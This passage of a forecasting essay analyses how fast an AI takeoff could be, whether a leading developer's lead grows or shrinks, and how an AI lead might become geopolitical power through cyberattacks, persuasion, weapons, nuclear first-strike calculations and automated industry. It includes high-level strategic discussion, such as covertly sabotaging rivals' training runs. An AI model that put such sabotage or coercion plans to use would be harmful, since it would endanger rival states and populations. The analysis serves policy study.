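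Forethought tested this idea by assuming that each time progress becomes twice as fast, the developer uses some of its gains to halve its training time. This hardly changed the results. But the simulation lets training time shrink as far as necessary, and Ord doubts that training time can shrink that far.

This objection applies most strongly to the four-month figures. If training a new model from scratch still takes three months, four months leave time for only one new generation. Three years of progress would have to come almost entirely from that generation and from improvements to models already trained. The objection applies less to the one-year figures, because a year leaves time for four generations even at today's training speed.

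Ord's argument also limits what followers can learn from early signs. A leader whose AI improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is clearly accelerating, but Ord shows that this pattern need not lead to a vertical curve, and that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule one out. He suggests requiring developers to report their generation times. A sharp drop in those times would warn outsiders when benchmark scores might not.

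### Whether experiments need too much compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the software-only loop by definition adds no chips. The most important dispute about the loop is probably whether this limit stops the acceleration.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter makes a good case that some software improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. One study compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much training. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient, with most of that gain coming from two innovations.

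If this is typical, developers got much of their past software progress by training ever larger models, which made a few good ideas more valuable. Estimates that attribute all of that progress to researchers overstate what more researchers could do with the same chips. A leader with millions of AI researchers but no additional compute might see its progress slow.

The study is weak evidence for such a large claim. Its experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure of 20,000 relies on extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay also argues that much recent progress came from better data, which may depend less on the size of training runs.

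Chan and colleagues describe another argument for a bottleneck, from work by Whitfill and Wu. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Better software would not remove this bottleneck, because it reduces the compute a given experiment needs but makes the leading models more powerful by the same factor. An experiment large enough to be informative would therefore still take up the same share of the chips.

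Eth and Davidson answer that AI researchers could learn much more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better instructions and tools for a finished model, need few large experiments.

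History gives them some support. As Forethought notes, more compute did not let developers run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because those models grew too. Software still improved quickly. Researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 team thought they would work only about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. However, this is an opinion, and a tenfold cut is modest compared with the change in an automated laboratory, which would have to share its chips among hundreds or thousands of times as much labour.

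The disagreement is mainly about how far thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's equation assumes that enough additional labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If some experiments are irreplaceable, even millions of very clever AI researchers will end up waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues found too little data to settle the question, but developers could investigate it by giving some research teams much less compute and measuring how far they fall behind.

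The two camps disagree less than their argument suggests. Epoch AI's essay predicts a strong bottleneck, but still gives a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within one year of AI automating the research. Forethought would count this as about five years of progress, and its results put the chance between 20 and 60 percent. Either estimate would give a government reason to prepare.

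### What AI has done to the pace so far

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. The best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. If the recent trend continues, they will handle projects of several months by mid-2028.

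AI could do a large share of research work and still speed up research only modestly. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only about 35 percent faster. The actual effect could be smaller, because people have to check the AI's work, or larger, because AI can try things that nobody had time for.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) by Cunningham and colleagues, where the test is whether AI could keep accelerating AI progress if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

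Anthropic concluded in April, though hesitantly, that Mythos Preview could not double the pace of progress. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Full automation could still have a large effect. In the same simple calculation, research becomes twice as fast when AI does half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Compute would run short well before research became a hundred times as fast, but most of the acceleration could still come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks that people do. A follower that watches only the leader's current pace could therefore be reassured until shortly before that pace increases.

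### How long a takeoff could last

To turn these speeds into a length of takeoff, one has to decide how much progress separates AI that automates much of AI research from AI that far exceeds human experts. Forethought offers a yardstick. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to o3, a model that could reason through difficult problems. If a takeoff requires between three and six years of progress at the recent pace, its length depends on the average speed-up:

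| Average speed of AI progress | Three years of progress take | Six years of progress take |
|---|---|---|
| Same as recently | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | Just under 4 months | About 7 months |
| 30 times as fast | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |

The top row describes a takeoff in which a shortage of compute, or tasks that only people can do, cancels most of the benefit of automation. The evidence doesn't rule this out. Forethought thinks that a threefold speed-up over a whole year is more likely than not after full automation, and that a tenfold one is possible. It thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

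Forethought's figures describe the fastest part of the acceleration. A whole takeoff also includes the months or years in which AI does much of the research but people still slow it down. But Forethought leaves out the new chips that would keep arriving throughout, which would speed up progress.

A reasonable range for the length of a takeoff is therefore about four months to six years, with one to two years as a central guess. The short end requires a large initial jump, no serious shortage of compute and much faster training than today. A takeoff of a few days, which Bostrom thought possible, would require AI to become vastly more capable with almost no retraining, and no current evidence shows that it could.

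## Whether a head start grows or shrinks as progress accelerates

If the lags measured so far are a guide, followers would enter a takeoff only months behind the leader. Those months would contain far more progress once AI improved faster. But the followers may also speed up and pick up the leader's discoveries. Kokotajlo and Christiano debated in 2019 whether one project could pull ahead under these conditions, and Kokotajlo later gave up a central step of his argument.

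### Why a lead of months might be decisive

For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that gradual takeoff, he thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo compared military strength across history using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 90 percent chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 had a 400-point advantage over the whole world of 1910. He thought that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country had held a similar advantage over the world of 30 years earlier. At sea, for example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else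 could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, what used to be 30 years of progress takes only 0.3 to 3 years, and a lead of that length should be enough.

The 30-year figure is rough. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because Europe couldn't have supplied it then. Another pointed out that the figure comes from great powers, which are already a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have to double some 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo doubted that income is a good guide to who can take over, but he agreed that the required lead must depend on size.

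He also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when everyone else combined invents more than it does. In his toy model, each project either publishes its discoveries for everyone to use or keeps them secret for its own use. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most discoveries to work with, even if the others together find more. If having more discoveries also helps a project find new ones faster, the leading project's advantage over the second-best grows.

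This works only if the leader can keep its secrets. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research, because they depend on people and institutions that would still work at about their usual pace. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The best of them is a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but the two are equivalent only if progress is 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then.

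### Christiano's objections

Kokotajlo had assumed that AI progress comes mostly from rare, smart people talking face to face, which would make it hard for rival projects to pool their work. Christiano replied in the comments that he thought most progress comes from compute, energy, data and other software, much of which a project has to get from the rest of the economy.

Christiano also thought the toy model left out trade. Companies license their private inventions and spend the income on further ones. A project that hoards everything gives up that income, so it can afford less compute and fewer of its rivals' inventions. It could make up for this by owning more compute than everyone else combined, but then it would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and Christiano would call it a coalition of states rather than a project.

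Kokotajlo answered that hoarding technology fails only in the long run. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. Armed forces routinely hoard technology. He conceded that very fast growth would make patience harder to finance, because the investors who could fund the leading project one year might be far poorer than those who could fund it the next. A government could solve this problem by taxing the whole booming economy and giving the money to one secret project.

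Another commenter suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI and keep its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. This is roughly what has happened. Christiano was right that the leaders would need the revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn it without publishing how they trained their models. Rivals still get some of the benefit by distilling those models.

The two disagreed less about states. Christiano's doubts were about companies, and he agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

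### Two cars on a ramp

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew part of his earlier argument about DSA (decisive strategic advantage) because he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp to a highway, one starting three seconds after the other. Suppose each car's speed increases by three metres per second every second. The first car is 13.5 metres up the ramp when the second one starts. Seven seconds later the gap has grown to 76.5 metres, but the second car still reaches every point on the ramp exactly three seconds after the first. Similarly, if two projects kept all their ideas secret and accelerated in the same way, the leader's stock of extra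 ideas would grow, but its lead in time would stay the same.

Real projects also use ideas that others have published. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. Public research is then like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies most of their acceleration. The first car still draws slightly further ahead in metres, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply because both cars cover those metres so quickly.

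Suppose the leader has 100 more ideas than the follower and each gains about 100 ideas a year, so the follower is a year behind. Then research everywhere becomes ten times as fast. Over the next year, both projects get 900 ideas from public research, while the leader finds 100 of its own and the follower 80. The leader's advantage grows from 100 ideas to 120. But the follower now gains 980 ideas a year, so it needs only about six weeks to gain another 120. Its lag has fallen from a year to about six weeks without any special effort to catch up.

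Shared ideas therefore weaken the original argument, though it would still hold under complete secrecy. Suppose progress is measured in years at the old pace, and a leader that starts three years ahead must be 30 years ahead to dominate. Everyone's pace then rises tenfold. If the projects behave like the two cars, the leader stays three calendar years ahead, which now amounts to 30 years' worth of progress and is enough to dominate. If nearly all progress comes from shared research, its lead is still only slightly more than three years' worth of progress, about a tenth of what it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

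He still believed that 0.3 to 3 years would be a decisive lead in such a takeoff and that leads of this length are fairly common, but he no longer believed that a leader could easily keep one. He made an exception for a takeoff in which research is very concentrated. He thought a single corporation that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he offered no calculation for this number. OpenAI and Anthropic may well each be near that share today if one counts only frontier AI research, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

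### Whether time or capability matters more for power

A reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was crude here. He said the newer view would gain support if historians found that the lead in years needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year.

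The outcome of a direct contest depends on what each side's AI can do at the time. If a follower's cyber defences fail against the leader's AI, it doesn't help that the follower would have had equally good AI a month later. From this point of view, the capability gap matters most, and a fixed lag in months becomes more dangerous as progress accelerates.

But a leader often needs time to use its advantage, and the calendar lag limits how long it alone has each capability. Suppose the leader's AI designs a better missile interceptor, and building enough of them takes a year. A follower one month behind would have an equally good design a month later and could start building its own. Even if the leader's AI remained far more capable throughout that year, the leader might have only a one-month head start in production. A short lag therefore protects followers more against slow uses of AI, such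 as building factories and weapons, than against uses that take effect within days.

Whether the capability gap grows also depends on how it is measured. If a company's output doubles every year, a rival six months behind always produces about 71 percent as much, even though the absolute difference in output grows. The rival's percentage falls only if growth keeps accelerating. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* applies this point to national economies. If AI makes economic growth accelerate, a country with a small initial lead could become ever larger relative to the others, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anybody.

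### A model of a follower that copies

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put both kinds of lead into one model in the November 2026 version of *Agreements Have a Clock*. In it, F is the leader's capability. It runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's monthly progress is:

**dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε**

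K is the leader's compute, and x is the share of it used for research to make its AI more capable. At full speed, this share is half. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is the help researchers get from AI of capability F. Gan assumes that AI at level 1 makes research ten times as fast as AI at level 0, and that compute doubles every six months. Together, these make the leader progress 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning.

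The follower's capability, F_B, grows from two sources:

**dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)**

The follower's own research also speeds up with better AI and more compute. In Gan's main case, it runs at 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage at the same capability and date, which is the pace the leader could reach with 1.7 percent of its compute. The second term is diffusion, through which the follower gains a share δ of the capability gap each month. Gan's value for δ is 10.6 percent.

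Suppose the follower is six months behind at the start of the takeoff and the leader stops. The gap is then 0.058 on Gan's scale. At first, diffusion narrows the gap by 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research narrows it by 0.0014, so 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. At that rate, it would catch up in less than eight months. But the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research, so catching up takes 12 months in total.

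A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current level, even if it copied nothing. It would take less time than the leader did because it would have today's compute, and the leader had less when it made the same progress.

None of these numbers is an estimate of how real rivals behave. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and an 18-month takeoff from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, and describes them as judgments in a worked example. He assumed most of the other values. The 81 percent is the share of diffusion that makes a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time in the model. In a simpler version, where the follower's own research runs at constant speed, the required share would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month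 lag.

A follower with the equivalent of 1.7 percent of the leader's compute also seems a poor model of China, whose AI clusters had about a fifth of the performance of American clusters by Segal's figures. In one of Gan's variants, the follower's own research runs at 42 percent of the leader's pace, which would take about 18 percent of the leader's compute. That follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 7.6 months to catch a halted leader.

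### A worked example with a leader that keeps going

If the leader doesn't stop, Gan's values give its capability after t months as:

**F(t) = −ln[1 − 0.492(e^(0.0578t) − 1)] / ln 10**

At month 12, for example, e^(0.0578t) is 2, so the expression in square brackets equals 0.508 and F is about 0.29. The leader reaches 0.49 at month 15 and 1 at month 18, so it makes about half of its progress in the last three months.

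Now imagine followers that go through the same stages a fixed number of months later, like the second car on the ramp. A follower with a six-month lag is where the leader was at month 12 when the leader finishes, and the others follow in the same way:

| Calendar lag | Capability gap at the start | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1 | Capability gap then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
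| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the six-month lag, the capability gap is only 0.10 at month 6, 0.20 at month 12 and 0.32 at month 15. More than half of the final gap opens after month 15. A follower that judged its position by this gap would see little change for most of the takeoff.

Under Gan's assumption of a tenfold speed-up between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.71 means that the leader, given the same compute, would do research about five times as fast as the follower six months behind. At the start, the leader was only 14 percent faster. It would end up about 1.8 times as fast as the follower one month behind.

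Holding the lag fixed is a simplification. In Gan's equations, a follower stays exactly six months behind if it has half the leader's compute and copies nothing. The follower in Gan's main case relies mostly on copying, and its lag shrinks slightly. Solving the two equations with both sides at full speed puts it at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1, roughly five months behind. The capability gap still grows elevenfold. The time the follower would need to catch up if the leader halted also falls, from 12 months to a low of 9.9 in Gan's calculation.

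Growing compute affects the lag much as the wind does in Kokotajlo's example, because compute depends on the date and grows for both leader and follower. A follower that starts six months behind, has the same compute as the leader, and copies nothing reaches 0.61 by month 18, when it is only about two months behind.

The size of these gaps depends heavily on the steep end of the curve. Gan's formula would make the leader infinitely capable at about month 19, so it can't stay accurate for long after month 18 and may already exaggerate progress in the last few weeks before then. If growing compute alone produced the 18-month takeoff, with no research speed-up from better AI, the follower with a fixed six-month lag would finish at 0.55 instead of 0.29. The length of the takeoff makes less difference. Stretching it to 36 months with the same tenfold speed-up raises the follower's final level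 only to 0.40, because most of the progress still comes near the end. The takeoff could also last much longer than 36 months. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### What faster or slower diffusion would do

Changing the diffusion rate in Gan's equations has a large effect on a follower with little compute. The figures below come from solving them for followers that all start six months behind and race at full speed:

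| Follower | Capability when the leader reaches 1 | Calendar lag then |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, without diffusion | Just below 0 | 19 months |
| Main case, diffusion halved | 0.22 | 8 months |
| Main case | 0.36 | 5 months |
| Main case, diffusion doubled | 0.52 | Just under 3 months |
| Half the leader's compute, without diffusion | 0.29 | 6 months |
| The leader's compute, without diffusion | 0.61 | 2 months |

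With doubled diffusion, a follower that does little research of its own ends up ahead of one that has half the leader's compute and copies nothing. Without diffusion, the follower that relies on copying makes almost no progress, so its position is secure only while the leader's methods keep spreading. A follower with plenty of compute can stay competitive even if the leader keeps its methods secret.

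In the simplest case, a follower does no research and copies a leader moving at constant speed. The follower eventually settles 1/δ months behind, which is about nine months at Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, no matter how fast the leader moves. If the leader moved ten times as fast, those nine months would contain ten times as much progress. Fast diffusion therefore shortens the lag in time, but it can't stop the capability gap from growing if the leader accelerates enough.

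Copying alone also never lets a follower pass the leader, since there is nothing left to copy once the two are level. In Gan's main case, the leader could use less than 1 percent of its compute for research and still stay ahead for as long as both continued. This would matter to a follower that hopes to lead, but not much to one that wants only near parity.

Gan keeps δ constant, which matches Kokotajlo's original claim that leaks and spying won't speed up with AI research. The assumption is debatable, because a follower's AI could help it read stolen code, reconstruct a method from hints in a publication, or test many versions of an idea until one works, and would help more as it improved. But people still have to recruit spies and persuade employees to change jobs. In the discussion under his retraction, Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would make a decisive lead more likely than in earlier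 technological revolutions, but he wasn't sure that they could outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in time.

### Theft and secrecy

If the follower in Gan's main case steals everything at month 15 and can use it immediately, it jumps from about 0.20 to the leader's level of 0.49. Its own research is still slow, so the leader pulls ahead again, and three months later the follower is at about 0.59, two months behind. The same theft at month 6 would help much less, raising the follower's final level only from about 0.36 to 0.39, because most of what it stole would have reached it anyway over the following year.

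A late theft is therefore worth more, but in practice a follower might not be able to use what it stole in time. Its engineers need to learn how an unfamiliar system works, and in a fast takeoff they may have only weeks before that system is out of date. The follower also needs its own data centers, much as countries once needed suitable shipyards to copy a new type of battleship. Countries that had the shipyards could switch to building the new type, and the arms race restarted on fairly equal terms.

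A leader that kept its methods and best models private would slow diffusion. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the leader halts, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which is roughly what chip restrictions might do, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Small cuts to diffusion or research speed have about the same effect, with a 10 percent cut to either adding around 0.6 months.

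Followers could try secrecy too. Gan's model has no term for what the leader learns from its followers, but the leader in Kokotajlo's example got 90 percent of its new ideas from public research. If the followers shared their discoveries only with one another, the leader would lose many of those ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that they could manage this. A large coalition has far more people who might leak or sell a secret than a single company does, so the leader could spy on the coalition more easily than the coalition could spy on the leader. To prevent this, the coalition might have to let a few people control its research. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest one if they joined forces, but they rarely join forces. He expected AI projects to form two or three blocs of similar strength instead.

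### A ceiling on progress

Everything above assumes that the leader keeps accelerating until month 18. If progress slows instead, the gap in capability shrinks each month even if the follower stays the same amount of time behind, just as two cars get closer together when each brakes on reaching a traffic jam.

A hard limit on AI quality would let followers catch up completely in that respect. Suppose AI could not improve beyond level 1 on Gan's scale, and the leader reached that limit at month 18. A follower with a fixed six-month lag would be at only 0.49 at month 21 but would reach the limit at month 24. The leader would have a very large advantage in AI quality for several months and then none, though it might still have more chips to run its AI on. If factories and robots kept multiplying for years after software stopped improving, a country six months late with its AI could take part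 in most of that growth.

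## How long a lead in AI takes to become power over rivals

A more capable model gives a leader power over its rivals only when someone uses it on their networks, politics, armed forces or markets. In the worked example, the leader finished its takeoff six months before a follower with a fixed lag would have. Whether six months is long enough to gain that power depends on how fast each use takes effect and how much of the effect a follower can undo.

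Like IAPS, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. A country at level 30 on some scale of capability might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

AI is still a small part of the economy. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of world output of about $100 trillion. Revenue understates use, since many people use AI for free. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

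### Cyber operations

A cyberattack requires little physical equipment beyond chips and a network connection, and a leading developer has both. Current models are already dangerous. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in September 2026. According to Binder, the American government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because it was so good at hacking.

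A leader with such a model might break into many systems within days, but keeping control of them is harder because the victim can disconnect machines, restore backups and fix the security flaws. Blacking out a rival's electricity grid would do great harm, but the leader gains lasting power only if it can attack again faster than the rival makes repairs, or if it follows up with troops or a demand that the rival accepts. Nobody knows how long an attacker with much better AI could keep a major state's networks down.

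The leader may gain most by sabotaging its rivals' own AI projects. If it can spoil a training run without anyone noticing, the follower loses months and the lead grows by the same amount. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* lists such sabotage among the ways a company might protect a monopoly on the best AI.

A follower can use its own AI to look for flaws in its systems before the leader finds them. Even an older model would catch some, though technicians still have to install the fixes in power stations, hospitals and military bases. The follower can also keep essential equipment off the network and train people to run it by hand.

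Followers can attack too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security for AI developers, on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would probably not get them to level 4 or 5. A follower might therefore steal a copy of the model the leader was using to attack.

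### Persuasion

AI can write messages in seconds, but they bring power only when people act on them. Voters have to wait for an election and legislators for a budget, and an officer has to decide to disobey an order. A government that controls its country's media can also block a foreign campaign. Winning over a large rival country would probably take years, if it worked at all.

A leader could get results sooner by influencing the few hundred people who decide whether its rivals mobilize. It might convince an allied government that its lead is harmless, or set members of a coalition against each other. Neither tactic would give the leader control over another country, but each could add months to the time rivals take to notice the threat and decide whether to mobilize, while the leader's other advantages grew.

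Persuasion could also worsen a crisis. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that AGI would allow large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties. Leaders already overloaded with AI-generated information and short of time might then misjudge each other's strength.

If the leader is a company, its own government may be the main target. In Forethought's scenario, the company lobbies hard, fights antitrust cases in court and makes officials depend on its services, hoping to keep its monopoly for months or years.

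Followers can protect themselves by keeping foreign AI out of government offices and by agreeing in advance what will trigger a response. A campaign has less effect on a decision that officials made before it began.

### Weapons research

An AI might design a better drone in an afternoon, but engineers still have to build and test it, a government has to order it, factories have to make thousands, and soldiers have to learn to use them. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics make this point about new ideas in general.

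Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, so a leader may have excellent weapon designs years before it has many of the weapons.

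Improving the software for existing weapons is quicker. An army could improve how its drones navigate or how it reads satellite images without building new hardware, so the change might take weeks. New biological weapons might also need little industry, and some analysts fear that AI would help those attacking with them more than those defending against them. But a disease that could spread back to the attacker's own population would be of little use for controlling other countries.

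A follower can respond to a new weapon by copying it, finding a countermeasure or buying more of what it already has. Each response takes time, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that the systems most critical to strategic defence generally take a very long time to modify. If AI greatly speeds up science, a defender might never catch up with the new ways of defeating those systems. The leader faces similar delays with its own new systems, which gives followers some protection unless the leader has also learned to build much faster.

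### Whether nuclear weapons still protect a weaker state

A nuclear threat protects a weaker state only if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this in a formula for how much a successful first strike must be worth before an attacker will risk it:

**V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π**

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack itself. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the chance of success is 1 percent, victory must be worth 10,000 to justify the strike. At 50 percent it must be worth 102, and at 90 percent only about 12. A weaker state therefore stays safe while the attacker's chance of success is low, even if the attacker is far richer.

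The paper argues that a race to AGI is different because the loser has no second strike, but this assumes that whoever gets AGI first dominates its rival in every domain. The rival's submarines would still be at sea when the leader's AI was ready. The leader would have to use its AI to find them, disable them or stop their missiles.

Aschenbrenner has in mind better sensors and mass-produced interceptors. Analysts have also suggested swarms of autonomous weapons that could strike the arsenal or its command centres faster than people could react. Cyberattacks could cut the links between a government and its forces. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

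Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. If a state has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 90 percent of them, and missile defences stop 90 percent of the rest, three get through. If both figures rise to 99 percent, the chance that any warhead gets through falls to about 3 percent, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because one mistake about where the submarines hide could leave several untouched. The leader also cannot rehearse the attack on the real arsenal, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate of whether the attack would work.

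James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if the attacker had superintelligence. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, constant innovation could probably always preserve a state's ability to retaliate, but it would risk a destabilizing arms race.

If the right sensors already exist, better analysis of their data might reveal the follower's launchers within months. A missile shield would take longer because it needs large numbers of interceptors and the factories to build them. The follower can move its launchers or raise its alert level quickly, but it needs years to build new submarines. Its nuclear forces are therefore likely to protect it through a takeoff of a year or two, although a sudden breakthrough in detection or cyber operations could prove this wrong.

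Even a false belief that deterrence is failing would be dangerous. A state that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to launch on weaker evidence or to automate the decision. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to states that are falling behind.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that such states might accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent what they fear most, which is that a leader with powerful AI would destroy their sovereignty. It calls this "trampling." This risk of war gives a leader a reason to stop well short of conquest, even if it thinks it would win.

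### Factories and robots

Military power has long depended on industry, which depends on workers. If robots could do all physical work, a country could build more workers as well as more machines, and each round of production would make the next one larger. Binder calculates how fast production could grow this way.

Binder uses the American government's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list the machines and buildings each industry needs. If an economy needs one year of its output to build everything that produces that output, including robots, it could double in a year by reinvesting everything. Binder calculated the doubling time for 402 industries, using American production methods from 2017 with robots in place of people, and found that it was about one year. With construction delays included, it is still well under two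 years. If people consumed half of the output, it would be 20 months.

The robots need not be expensive. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock.

Growth would start slowly because very few suitable robots exist and the tools to make them are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *The industrial explosion* expects faster early growth, arguing that AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. Robots would then take over and double about once a year. Binder assumes no new technology, which may explain much of the difference.

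Once output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production, including weapons. Earlier, while electricity is doubling only every four years, the same lead gives about 1.4 times as much electricity. If the follower follows the same growth path two years later, the ratio levels off at four. A fourfold advantage in drones and shells might win a conventional war, but it would not by itself eliminate the rival's nuclear weapons.

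The main doubt is whether robots can do the work. Binder's examples of current robot dexterity are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and he says present AI is not close to AGI. He argues that a few tasks that could not be automated would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This holds only if the workers freed from the other tasks can do the remaining one, which may require skills or licences they do not have.

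Governments could also forbid or delay the factories. Binder thinks this would fail in the long run because any country that allowed them would become much richer. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about his work, allows for heavy regulation in its estimate of roughly annual doubling.

A follower may have a good chance in this contest, because it only needs AI good enough to run factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power. China already generates far more electricity than the United States. A follower can also refuse to sell the leader machine tools, minerals or chipmaking equipment while the leader still needs them.

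### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant through growth alone, provided that growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that this could happen because output could buy more AI and robot labour, which would then produce more output. A larger economy would therefore grow faster than a smaller one:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

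Y₀ is a country's output at the start, and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent, and neither trades with or copies the other. By the time the larger bloc's output has grown tenfold, the smaller bloc's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc produces 86 percent of the total.

Trade among rivals raises the share of world output a leader needs to pull ahead of them. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so a leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the others traded among themselves, and it would need more than half to stay ahead. The United States has about 25 percent today. Britain's share rose eightfold with the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already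 have more than half.

The leader would also have to do without some foreign goods. No country makes every part of an advanced chip, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Forethought thinks a leader might accept this loss if growth soon made up for it, or might threaten to end trade to get better terms. The leader could also reduce its trade with other countries gradually.

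Forethought considers the spread of AI to other countries the strongest objection. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. For example, a German factory might use American AI to learn how to build robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

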